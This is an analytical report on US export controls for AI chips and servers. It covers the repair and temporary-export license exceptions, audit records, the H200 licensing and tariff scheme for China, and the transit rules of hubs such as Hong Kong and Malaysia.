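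RPL also requires the supplier to check the equipment's history. The original export must have been lawful, and everyone involved must have complied with the conditions of its authorization. Only the original exporter, or a party that has confirmed the authority for the original transaction, may send parts. A re-exporter must also make sure the owner is still using the equipment lawfully. If a distributor in Taipei receives an order for two H100 boards from an unfamiliar data center in Malaysia, it has to find out how the servers got there, which may be difficult if the data center bought them second-hand.

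#### Serviced goods and whole replacements

Servicing includes overhaul and reconditioning but may not improve the equipment's basic characteristics. For returns to D:1 countries other than China, BIS also requires that the party returning the serviced goods be the one that received the original license, and that the end use and end user be unchanged. An independent workshop that never held the license therefore can't use RPL to return a server to its owner in one of those countries.

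It is unclear whether leaving China out of that provision places it under the looser general rule, which allows returns "to any destination", or means that BIS gives no permission for returns to China at all. The rules on whole replacements favor the looser reading, because there BIS clearly exempts China from a time limit that it applies to the rest of D:1. A workshop would still be wise to ask BIS before relying on that reading.

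To replace a whole server under RPL, the supplier must show that the defective one was originally exported under a license or other US government authorization. This could be difficult in Malaysia, where many servers arrived before November 2026, while BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for them. The supplier also can't use RPL to replace equipment that has worn out through normal use, though the owner of a worn-out server may be able to get new parts for it.

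#### Equipment of doubtful legal status

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, restated the license requirement for companies that meet the headquarters test. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS added that, until further notice, the guidance didn't require genuine data-center operators otherwise complying with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips. An operator could rely on this to let its own technicians keep servicing chips. It gives less protection to a supplier shipping a new part, because RPL separately requires that the original export was lawful.

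### Who holds the evidence

When a server leaves the US under TMP, the main record the government receives is the Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing. BIS generally requires one for exports worth more than $2,500, and any current data-center GPU exceeds that value. The filing lists the parties, quantity, value, classification and license exception. If the item has a ".z" classification, the description must begin with ".z", which makes these shipments easier to find.

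The exporter normally files before departure, because BIS can refuse permission to file later for items this tightly controlled. The filing is therefore evidence of what the exporter declared on the day of shipment. BIS requires serial numbers in the filing for firearms exported under TMP, but not for servers. Tools of trade can be exempt from filing, but the license exception must then appear on the air waybill or another loading document.

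Most of the other evidence stays with the companies. BIS's *Part 762* requires them to keep contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records for five years after the export, any known re-export or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. This applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in the transaction as a principal or agent, and to anyone abroad whom another EAR provision requires to keep records.

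A parallel Census Bureau rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires exporters, foreign buyers, agents and carriers to keep shipment documents for five years from the date of export, unless another agency requires longer. If a server stays abroad for four years under an extension, a foreign carrier bound only by the Census rule could discard its outbound shipment documents a year after the server returns.

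| Record | Who holds it | Who sees it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEI filing | Exporter or agent; US government | Census Bureau, BIS | What the exporter declared, including the quantity and exception |
| Outbound air waybill | Exporter, agent, carrier | The parties; officials who inspect the shipment or request it | The carrier accepted a consignment for that destination |
| Purchase invoice and asset register | Owner | BIS on request | Who owned the server, if the entries identify it |
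| Repair order or exhibition contract | Exporter and workshop or organizer | BIS on request | The agreed purpose and who was due to have custody |
| Storage receipts and access logs | Exporter, warehouse or exhibition organizer | BIS on request, if the holder must keep them | Where the server was and who could reach it |
| Return waybill and import papers | Exporter, carrier, customs in the country of return | Customs; BIS on request | Goods matching the description came back |
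| Workshop's letter about scrapped parts | Workshop and exporter | BIS on request | What the workshop claimed |

BIS does not require exporters to keep some documents that would be useful in a dispute over a repair, including inspection certificates, warranty certificates and forms reporting problems with shipments of export parts. Exporters must keep emails in which a workshop discusses a failed GPU, but not the GPU's inspection certificate.

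If a server sent out under (a)(6) returns to Texas, US customs receives import papers, but TMP doesn't require anyone to match them with the export filing. Nobody has to report the return to BIS, so BIS will probably learn that a server is missing only if the exporter applies for an extension, someone reports a violation, or officials request the records or visit the workshop. BIS can order an individual exporter to give notice before using an exception, but the notice would cover the outbound trip.

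BIS requires better records for some goods than it does for AI chips. When a company uses RPL for military items in the "600 series" or for certain explosives detectors, it must record the type of repair, the item's location, the recipient and the quantity, and keep a certification that the replaced item was destroyed or returned.

### Forty GPUs go out for repair

Suppose a Texas company sends 40 GPU modules to an independent workshop in Penang, Malaysia, under paragraph (a)(6). Five months later, the workshop returns 37 with a letter saying it scrapped the other three. A BIS auditor then asks the company for its file on the shipment.

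The auditor can establish that the company declared 40 modules on export and 37 on return, and that those 37 returned within a year. Invoices can show that the company owned the modules, and its emails may show whether it had agreed to sell any before they left. The workshop's letter is the only evidence of what happened to the missing three.

The auditor should ask what the workshop means by "scrapped". If technicians destroyed the three modules during the repair, TMP doesn't require their return. If the workshop kept them because they weren't worth fixing, the owner must still bring them back within the year or obtain a license to leave them in Penang. Photographs of the broken modules and a recycler's receipt would support the workshop's account, but neither identifies the modules unless it records their serial numbers.

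The count also doesn't prove that the 37 modules are the ones that left. The workshop could have kept working modules and returned another customer's defective modules of the same model. If the company recorded the serial numbers before shipment and checked them on return, it would have caught a simple swap, but not one in which the workshop also moved the labels. The serial numbers would also identify the three missing modules if they turned up elsewhere.

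A full count can also be misleading. Suppose the workshop had replaced the three dead modules with others from its own stock and returned 40. The import into the United States would need no authorization under the EAR, and the quantities would match. But three of the original modules would still be in Malaysia, and the import papers would not show this without serial numbers.

The auditor may also have trouble getting the workshop's records. BIS can subpoena a company in the United States and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. People abroad who must keep records under the EAR have to produce them on request, but it is unclear whether this duty applies to the workshop. It sent the modules back to the United States, which is not a re-export, and it may have no American presence. The owner can avoid this problem with a repair contract that requires the workshop to keep records and give auditors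 access.

Three losses out of 40 might be normal. To judge whether the workshop reports too many, BIS would need figures from the workshop's other customers, each of which has only its own records.

### The repair market in China

GPUs that one workshop considers beyond repair may still have buyers. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (July 2025) found that around a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips. Two of the companies, both in Shenzhen, gave that count. They mainly repaired H100s but also worked on A100s and other models.

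One of the two companies had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. It said it was repairing up to 500 of them a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and its advertising showed a test room with space for 256 servers. The other had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of a GPU's original price. Their services included diagnosing and repairing circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

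The owners of these chips have few alternatives. Buying, selling and repairing them is legal in China, but Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products there. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that fails within the warranty period, normally three years. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, and that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years.

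At full capacity, the two companies could repair 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. This isn't an estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China, because the companies reported their own figures anonymously and had a commercial reason to make the business look large, and because one chip can need repair more than once. Some of the A100s may also have arrived legally, since the model was on sale for more than two years before the United States restricted it in 2022. The H100s are stronger evidence of smuggling, because the United States banned their sale to China before they launched.

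BNN Bloomberg doesn't report that any of these chips or spare parts left another country under TMP or RPL. If a Shenzhen workshop can fix a GPU for a tenth of its original price, though, a broken GPU is worth buying, even if only for parts. The workshop in Penang could have sold the three modules in Shenzhen and sent the Texas company the same letter.

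## Bringing chips into the United States temporarily or in transit

A foreign server brought to the United States for a trade fair, a test or a change of aircraft may need two permissions. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can admit it duty-free on the promise that it will leave. The owner may also need authorization under the EAR to take it out again. Part (b) of TMP authorizes some of these shipments, and several of its paragraphs depend on which customs procedure the importer chose.

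### Cargo passing through

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells a server to a company in Chile. The server lands in Los Angeles, travels by truck to Miami and flies on to Santiago. In Los Angeles, the carrier or its agent files a Transportation and Exportation (T&E) entry, which describes the goods and names Miami as the port of exit. A bonded carrier then takes custody and has 30 days to reach Miami. It reports the server's arrival and later its export, and the export report closes the entry.

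If the flight to Santiago leaves from Los Angeles, the agent files an Immediate Exportation (IE) entry instead, and the server stays under bond at that port. In both cases, the guarantee is the carrier's custodial bond, which covers its handling of all bonded cargo.

Paragraph (b)(1) of TMP authorizes the export of goods moving under either entry. BIS excludes goods that came in under an International Import Certificate, a document in which the importer makes commitments to the US government about where the goods will go. BIS waives the paragraph's own limits for shipments from Canada to any foreign destination, but the section 740.2 restrictions still apply. A server traveling from Toronto to Riyadh therefore still needs a license if handlers unload it in New York on the way.

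A separate permission covers cargo that stays aboard its original aircraft. It ends if the aircraft breaks down and the airline moves the cargo to another plane, and the shipper then needs (b)(1) or a license. BIS has another rule for shipments that start in Mexico or Canada and cross the United States only to reach another place in the same country. Under that rule, a server trucked from Monterrey to Tijuana through Texas needs no license.

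An importer can also store goods in a bonded warehouse for up to five years without paying duty. BIS treats the goods as still in transit if they leave the warehouse under a "withdrawal for export" entry, but any processing there ends that status. If a technician replaces a server's GPUs in the warehouse, the owner can't use (b)(1) to export the server, even with the right customs entry.

Goods can stay in a foreign-trade zone with no time limit. The zone operator posts a bond and keeps an inventory, and goods can leave for another country under a transportation and exportation (T&E) or immediate exportation (IE) entry. BIS's note on warehouses doesn't mention zones, so an exporter should ask BIS before treating a long stay in a zone as transit.

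### Trade fairs, tests and returns

The usual procedure for a server that will be used in the country is temporary importation under bond (TIB). The importer chooses a heading in chapter 98 of the US tariff that matches the purpose of the import, such as testing or repair, and posts a bond. The server can stay for one year, and CBP can extend this to three. The importer gives CBP an opportunity to examine the server before it leaves, and afterward submits proof of export to close the bond. Destroying the server under customs supervision also closes it. Goods imported for sale don't qualify for TIB.

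An exhibitor can use an ATA carnet instead of a temporary importation under bond (TIB). A customs officer keeps one voucher when the server arrives and stamps another when it leaves. The United States accepts carnets only for professional equipment, commercial samples and exhibition goods, so a server brought in for repair normally requires a TIB. Taiwan is outside the ATA Convention, and its exhibitors use a parallel document called a TECRO/AIT carnet.

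If the exit stamp is missing, the carnet's guarantor can rely on another country's customs record of the goods' arrival. For export control, that record is better evidence than an American exit stamp because it shows where the server went.

TMP has three paragraphs for these movements:

- Paragraph (b)(2) covers goods imported for marketing or display under a bond that requires their export. They can go home or, with exceptions, to a third country.
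- Paragraph (b)(3) lets foreign-origin goods return to the country they came from if nobody has enhanced their capabilities in the United States.
- Paragraph (b)(4) lets goods that CBP or another agency refused to admit return to their country of origin.

BIS doesn't specify whether a carnet counts as a bond under (b)(2), but an exhibitor taking items straight home can use (b)(3), which doesn't depend on the customs entry. BIS doesn't require export filings for (b)(3) shipments to give the license exception's code or the item's classification, so an analyst who searched the filings for AI servers leaving under TMP could miss these returns. For firearms, by contrast, BIS requires serial numbers on both entry and export under paragraph (b)(5).

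None of these paragraphs passes the filter for Saudi Arabia. Suppose a Saudi company brings its own server to a fair in Las Vegas under a TIB. CBP requires the server to leave within a year, but the EAR prohibit sending it back to Riyadh without a license. The company should apply for that license before the server leaves Saudi Arabia. If the server came to the United States for repair instead, RPL could authorize its return.

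| Customs procedure | Time limit | Guarantee | Close-out | TMP paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T&E entry | 30 days between ports; 60 by barge | Carrier's custodial bond | Carrier's report of export | (b)(1) |
| IE entry | Export from the port of arrival; unclaimed cargo normally goes to a customs-approved warehouse after 15 days | Carrier's custodial bond | Report of export | (b)(1) |
| TIB | One year, extendable to three | Importer's bond, usually twice the duty and fees | Proof of export or supervised destruction | (b)(2) or (b)(3) |
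| ATA carnet | Up to one year | Import charges plus 10 percent | Stamped re-export voucher | (b)(3); (b)(2) unclear |
| Bonded warehouse | Five years | Importer's and warehouse's bonds | Withdrawal for export or US use, or destruction | (b)(1), if no processing |
| Foreign-trade zone | None | Zone operator's bond | Export, entry for US use, or destruction | (b)(1) unclear after storage |

### What the guarantee is worth

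CBP normally sets a temporary-import bond at twice the duty and fees that would be due on an ordinary import. Most data-center servers enter the United States free of ordinary duty, and the country has no value-added tax. Without an additional tariff, the importer of a $300,000 server arriving by air would owe little more than a processing fee, which CBP caps at about $650. The bond would then be about $1,300, or less than half a percent of the server's value. CBP can demand a larger bond, but the standard formula doesn't account for the server's resale price in Shenzhen.

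The 25 percent tariff of January 2026 changes this for a few chips. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), sets two technical ranges. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200. The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which includes AMD's MI325X.

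A $300,000 H200 server would owe $75,000 in duty and need a bond of about $151,000. An H100 server has too little memory bandwidth for either range, and a server with Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both. At the same price, each would need a bond of only about $1,300. The B200, which Washington is not willing to license to China, therefore needs a much smaller bond than the H200, which it is willing to license. An H200 server may also need only the small bond if it comes in for repair, because the president's tariff exempts chips for repairs performed in the United States.

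Liability under the carrier's bond for goods in transit is tied more closely to the cargo's value. If goods go missing, CBP can claim their full value, or three times their value if they are restricted or prohibited, up to the limit of the bond. But CBP can reduce a claim, and one truckload of AI servers may be worth more than the bond.

A larger temporary-import bond would still secure only the importer's obligation to send the server out of the country. An importer that keeps the server in Texas forfeits the bond, even though a server that stays in the country poses little export control problem.

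### In-bond cargo with no proof of departure

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2007 that CBP couldn't reliably tell whether even in-bond cargo had left the country. CBP collected less information about this cargo than about ordinary imports and didn't consistently match the records that opened a movement with those that closed it. When a movement stayed open, officials often couldn't tell whether the goods had left the country, had properly entered at another port or had entered the American market without anyone paying duty. Carriers had 15 to 60 days to reach their destination, depending on the means of transport, and could change that destination without telling CBP.

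CBP rewrote the rules in 2017. It now requires electronic applications, a six-digit tariff number and permission before a carrier changes the destination port. It also set the general 30-day limit and gave carriers two business days to report arrival and export. These changes make an overdue movement easier to find, and they address much of what GAO criticized.

These customs records are less useful for finding AI chips. The tariff numbers for AI servers and GPU boards also cover ordinary computers and parts, and the in-bond application has no field for the export control classification. Goods traveling in bond between two foreign countries are also generally exempt from the Electronic Export Information filing. When an AI server crosses the United States on its way to Chile, CBP may have a complete and timely record that doesn't identify it as an AI server.

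### H200 chips on their way to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the largest temporary-import route for AI chips in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licenses for selling H200-class chips to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for a direct shipment from Taiwan to Shenzhen. The chips must therefore go to the United States for testing and then back across the Pacific.

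To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already be on sale in the United States. The applicant has to certify that:

- the exports won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers;
- total exports of the product to China and Macau won't exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States;
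- the chips aren't for military or weapons use;
- the recipient has physical security and procedures for screening remote users.

The policy applies only to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company can therefore seek case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in its Malaysian data center.

Before the rule existed, Tom's Hardware's *Trump approves Nvidia H200 exports to China, with 25% fee attached* reported that the government would collect its fee when the chips arrived in the United States for a security review. The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, which probably explains why the president imposed an import tariff instead. But the tariff covers a much narrower range of chips than the licensing limits allow. An H100 is slow enough for case-by-case review but falls outside the tariff, so an exporter that met the other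 conditions could send it through the same process without paying the 25 percent.

#### Avoiding or recovering the tariff

When exporters re-export imported goods, they can often recover most of the import duty through a refund called drawback, but the president expressly ruled out drawback for this tariff. Although he exempted several American uses, including large data centers, startups, and research and development, the law firm WSGR notes that chips exported after US testing are not exempt. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* that such chips would "presumably" be subject to the tariff on arrival.

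The word "presumably" is justified, because the tariff applies to goods entered or withdrawn from a warehouse "for consumption". That leaves three possible ways around it:

- **Foreign-trade zone.** The importer must admit the chips in "privileged foreign status", which fixes how the tariff will treat them if they later enter the American market. Exporting them directly from the zone normally incurs no duty. BIS requires the test to take place in US customs territory, which excludes the zone, but the lab needs only a sample. On a literal reading, the exporter could send the sample to the lab and leave the rest of the shipment in the zone.
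- **Bonded warehouse.** A warehouse is inside customs territory, and withdrawal for export isn't withdrawal for consumption. If customs allowed the lab to take its samples there, the rest of the shipment could leave without paying.
- **TIB.** U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) confirms that goods entered under chapter 98 keep the benefit of that chapter's terms, and chapter 98 includes temporary imports for testing. The law firm ST&R likewise describes qualifying chapter 98 goods as wholly or partly exempt. But the importer would have to persuade CBP that chips already promised to a Chinese buyer aren't "imported for sale".

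An exporter cannot safely rely on any of these routes for its business. The government designed the scheme to collect 25 percent, and BIS can deny a license to an exporter that avoids paying. An exporter that wants to try one of the routes should get a written ruling from CBP and disclose the plan in its license application.

#### What the laboratory verifies

The lab must be headquartered in the United States, have no owner from Macau or a D:5 country, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and built-in memory don't exceed the figures in the license application. The exporter must give BIS the lab's certificate before the chips leave.

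Checking a sample of chips can catch an exporter that labels faster chips as H200s, but BIS hasn't set a minimum sample size. If 1 percent of the chips in a large shipment were mislabeled, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so about 5 percent of the time.

The regulation requires the lab to check only the product's performance, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the test verifies "performance and security". The lab doesn't have to look for tampering, add a tracking feature or record every chip's serial number, and its certificate doesn't show who will use the chips after export. To determine who will use them, BIS depends on the recipient's screening procedures, a list of intended remote users in China and certain other countries, and its own checks. BIS has promised to confirm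 applicants' certifications routinely, by any methods it considers appropriate.

#### Matching imports, tests and exports

Three sets of records could show whether every chip that entered for this trade left for the licensed buyer: CBP's import entries, BIS's lab certificates, and the export filings, which give the license and the quantity shipped. The tariff helps because CBP requires importers to use heading 9903.79.01 for H200-class chips that don't qualify for an exemption. CBP also tells importers to list any chapter 98 number before the tariff heading, which should make a temporary import under bond easy to find.

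Suppose 10,000 H200s arrive under that heading, the lab certifies the shipment, and the exporter declares 9,600 on departure. The other 400 may be in storage or with an American customer, and the exporter should be able to show which. If the export filings instead show 10,400 chips, the extra 400 may have entered duty-free, perhaps on a claim that they were for a US data center.

The comparison is reliable only if the records use the same unit. An import entry may list an eight-GPU server as one item, while BIS calculates the 50 percent cap in total TPP. A list of GPU serial numbers attached to the import entry, the lab certificate and the export filing would solve this, but BIS doesn't require one.

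BIS also has to add up exports from all exporters of a product to check them against the cap. If customers in the United States have received a million H200s since the product went on sale, 500,000 may go to China. Two exporters could each certify less than that but exceed it together.

#### How many chips have moved

The Chinese government has restricted the trade more than the American conditions have. In January 2026, heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in* cited a Reuters report that the Chinese government had told customs officers not to admit H200s. Li's (2026) *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* reports that the United States had licensed more buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible.

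Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products to China in the quarter ending October 25. But on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Even if all of it came from H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, it would represent about 80,000 chips. That is broadly consistent with Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Washington had approved ten buyers.

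Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. If deliveries were still negligible in July, earlier ones are unlikely to explain the difference. Some chips may have been in storage without Nvidia having recorded a sale, or the estimate may be wrong.

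The import records could help settle this. If all 600,000 chips had passed through the United States and importers had paid the tariff on a value of $30,000 each, CBP would have collected $4.5 billion. Under the 50 percent cap, American customers would also have had to receive at least 1.2 million H200s.

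## How transit hubs treat chips that are passing through

The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are subject to Hong Kong law as well as the EAR, and so is a server that spends two hours there between flights. Each transit hub sets its own rules for what may pass through, usually based on whether the cargo leaves its ship or aircraft and whether the item is on the hub's control list. Governments amend these lists more often than the laws behind them, so a forwarder should check the current lists before booking a route.

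### Staying aboard or changing planes

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer flies a server to Jakarta through Hong Kong. If the server stays in the hold, the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department treats it as in transit and normally requires no license. The exceptions are goods that could help produce weapons of mass destruction and items in Schedule 2 of the territory's strategic commodities regulations. Hong Kong Customs gives nuclear-related articles and munitions as examples of Schedule 2 goods, so an ordinary AI server wouldn't fall under Schedule 2.

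If handlers move the server to another plane, Hong Kong treats the stop as an import followed by an export. An item on the control list then needs both an import and an export license, whatever its destination. According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Trading Firms*, importers should present the import license to the carrier. WorldECR's *Hong Kong publishes updated Air Transhipment Cargo Exemption Scheme list* (2018) describes a scheme that exempts registered airlines, ground handlers and freight forwarders from individual licenses when they transship specified commodities by air, subject to conditions.

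Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act makes the same distinction between cargo that stays aboard and cargo that is unloaded. Under the act's regulations, less sensitive listed goods can generally change ships or planes without a permit if they travel on a through bill of lading or air waybill, stay inside the free trade zone, and leave within 45 days of arriving by sea or 21 days of arriving by air. An agent who needs to store a listed server for longer should get a permit first.

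The European Union requires no permit for transit by default, even if handlers unload the goods. Its definition of transit includes transshipment within a free zone and direct re-export from temporary storage, where goods can stay for up to 90 days. Under Article 7 of Regulation 2021/821, a member state's authorities can prohibit the transit of a listed item or require a permit for it if the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. It is unclear whether China counts as such a country, because EU leaders adopted the 1989 embargo on China as a political declaration.

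EU law is stricter about a change of destination. An owner might redirect a server to Shenzhen while it is passing through Frankfurt on its way to Istanbul. If the change requires a new exit declaration, the movement becomes a re-export, and a listed server then needs an ordinary export authorization.

Taiwan requires permits to export listed goods, but for goods passing through, it mainly requires them for shipments to restricted areas such as North Korea and Iran. For mainland China, the restricted-area rule has historically covered certain chipmaking equipment rather than servers. The United Arab Emirates has a broader rule, Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021, which requires a permit for the transit and transshipment of goods on the national control list, including in free zones.

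### Which AI chips are on the local lists

Transit hubs' control lists mostly follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Wassenaar has no equivalent of the US entry 3A090, so a hub that copies its list doesn't automatically control the GPUs that 3A090 covers.

A complete server can still fall under an older Wassenaar entry, 4A003, which covers computers by their "adjusted peak performance", a weighted measure of how fast they do arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. The threshold is 70 trillion operations per second. An H100 performs about 34 trillion such operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, so an eight-GPU server performs about 272 trillion. Applying the lower of the formula's two weights (0.3) reduces this to about 82 trillion, which is still over the threshold.

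Nvidia's newer B300 runs AI models much faster than the H100, but the company sharply cut its performance on 64-bit numbers, since AI models mostly use shorter ones. A server with eight B300s performs about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which is far below the threshold even with the higher weight of 0.9. Its encryption features might bring it under another entry. If they don't, a forwarder could need two licenses to move an H100 server between planes in Hong Kong and none to move the more powerful B300 server.

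The EU added some advanced computing circuits and assemblies to its list in 2025, so an exporter has to compare the chip's specifications with the current entries. The US classification number alone isn't enough to determine whether the chip is listed in any of these places.

### The EAR's Hong Kong paperwork condition

US law uses Hong Kong's licensing system as a check on some license exceptions. Section 740.2(a)(19) requires an exporter to hold either a copy of the Hong Kong import license or an official statement that none is needed. BIS requires the license to cover every item that needs one and to be valid on the date of shipment. Paragraph (a)(20) requires the same for re-exports from Hong Kong, with an export license in place of the import license.

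The condition applies only to items that BIS controls for national security, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, or certain nuclear reasons. BIS controls the 3A090 and 4A090 entries for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons, so the condition doesn't cover loose GPUs and servers in those entries. It does cover servers in 4A003.z, because BIS also controls that entry for national security. It also covers items in the encryption entries 5A002.z and 5A004.z, but not those in 5A992.z, the entry for mass-market encryption products.

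The result is much the same as under Hong Kong's own list. The exporter of an H100 server that meets the 4A003 threshold has to show BIS the paperwork from Hong Kong, while the exporter of a B300 server classified under 4A090 doesn't. The B300 exporter still needs an exception that remains available after the chip filter is applied, such as TMP (a)(6) for repair.

Even where the condition applies, the official statement offers little assurance. The Hong Kong government can publish a general statement that an item needs no license, and exporters can reuse it as long as it remains accurate. BIS can learn from the statement that Hong Kong doesn't control the item, but not who will receive it.

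The condition also probably doesn't cover a server that only changes planes in Hong Kong on its way to Osaka, because BIS treats that shipment as an export to Japan. The forwarder may still need both Hong Kong licenses, but BIS's exception doesn't depend on them.

### Malaysia's directive of July 2025

Malaysia went further than the other hubs by writing the US thresholds into its own rules. On July 14, 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issued *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025*, which covers the export, transshipment and transit of AI chips. Its annex uses the same performance thresholds as 3A090.a. It also covers a less powerful class of chips, as well as computers that contain chips from either class. It has no entry for loose high-bandwidth memory.

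The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that aren't on Malaysia's Strategic Items List. Anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that such goods are for a "restricted activity" must notify the ministry at least 30 days before moving them. A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with someone engaged in such activities. Once notified, officials decide whether to allow the movement, and the shipper then applies for a permit.

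#### Whether every shipment needs a permit

The same day, MITI announced in a press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), that "all" movements of these chips required a permit. The directive, by contrast, isn't limited to US-origin chips and requires notice only when there is a known or suspected link to weapons.

The law firm Rahmat Lim took the narrower view of the notice requirement, concluding in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that a shipper with no reason to suspect such a link doesn't have to give notice. Baker McKenzie also questioned how closely MITI would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI applications.

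The ministry has kept to its broader reading. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells shippers to submit an assessment form if a product meets the specifications or they can't tell whether it does. This instruction has no weapons-related condition. According to Bernama's *Malaysia Practises Neutral, Inclusive Approach to AI Chip Access* (2025), the minister told parliament in November 2025 that all exports, transit and transshipment of AI chips required a permit.

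A forwarder should therefore submit the form for every covered shipment. Prosecutors may find the narrower reading harder to avoid, because failing to notify is an offense under section 12 itself. If a trader sent servers to a video company in Shanghai, the prosecution would probably have to show that the trader had grounds to suspect a link to weapons. Putting the chips on the Strategic Items List would remove this problem, because listed goods need a permit regardless of their use. MITI announced in July 2025 that it was reviewing that option, but a year later Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still described the chips as "unlisted". It also cites GATT's security exception and Resolution 1540, so Malaysia does treat the weapons resolution as support for controlling AI chips.

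Some servers may already be on the list under 4A003. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check this separately, because a listed server needs a permit even if the directive's annex doesn't cover it.

#### What the shipper has to provide

The assessment form has fields for the chip model, quantity, manufacturer, end user, intended use, ports and final destination, and for the carrier's name and air waybill number, if there are any. The rule applies in free industrial and commercial zones and sets no separate storage limit there. Companies with an internal compliance program can apply for permits covering several shipments, and MITI considers these applications case by case.

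The 30-day notice makes Malaysia impractical for last-minute routing. Under the ministry's reading, a forwarder whose flight to Jakarta is cancelled couldn't get servers there that week by changing planes in Kuala Lumpur.

Permit applicants must attach the re-export license from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification. This lets Malaysian officials use the US license as evidence without enforcing US law directly. But a shipment under a license exception has no license to attach, and the Penang workshop returning GPU modules to Texas wouldn't have one either. The form's checklist asks for the US license only "if applicable", so the workshop should explain in writing why it doesn't need one.

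Such a return would give Malaysia a record of 37 modules leaving, but the form doesn't ask for serial numbers or later proof that they arrived. If three modules stayed behind, MITI would have no record that 40 had come in, because importing AI chips requires no permit.

An individual who knowingly fails to notify faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both. A company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.9 million at November 2026 exchange rates), which is less than the value of seventeen servers at $300,000 each. The maximum penalties are halved if the failure is unintentional.

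#### How Malaysia has applied the directive

The main public test concerns Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that Speedmatrix brings its own servers into data centers where it is a tenant. On November 13, 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) said it was working with customs to find out whether chips brought into the country had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. It announced no finding of wrongdoing. It also stressed that its earlier visits to the data centers were routine and hadn't cleared the company.

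MITI was trying to reconstruct these movements sixteen months after the directive took effect. Permit files list only declared exports, so finding an undeclared one requires a record of what arrived and a check of what is still there.

The day before, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said that some companies rented data-center space, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. He added that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against re-exports of GPUs under US restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). If the directive clearly required a permit for every export, it would be hard to explain why the ministry needed this review for GPUs shipped after July 2025. The government may have been thinking of earlier shipments, or it may share some of the law firms' doubts.

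Malaysia has also acted on a US blacklist without writing it into Malaysian law. After BIS added seven companies connected with the region to its Entity List, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority prepared to advise data centers not to host, lease space to or serve them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes this as advice, so an operator that ignored it wouldn't necessarily break Malaysian law.

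#### The plan to disclose GPU imports

On November 12, Johari announced that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know where each data center is and which companies are behind it. At the time, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-center projects were operating.

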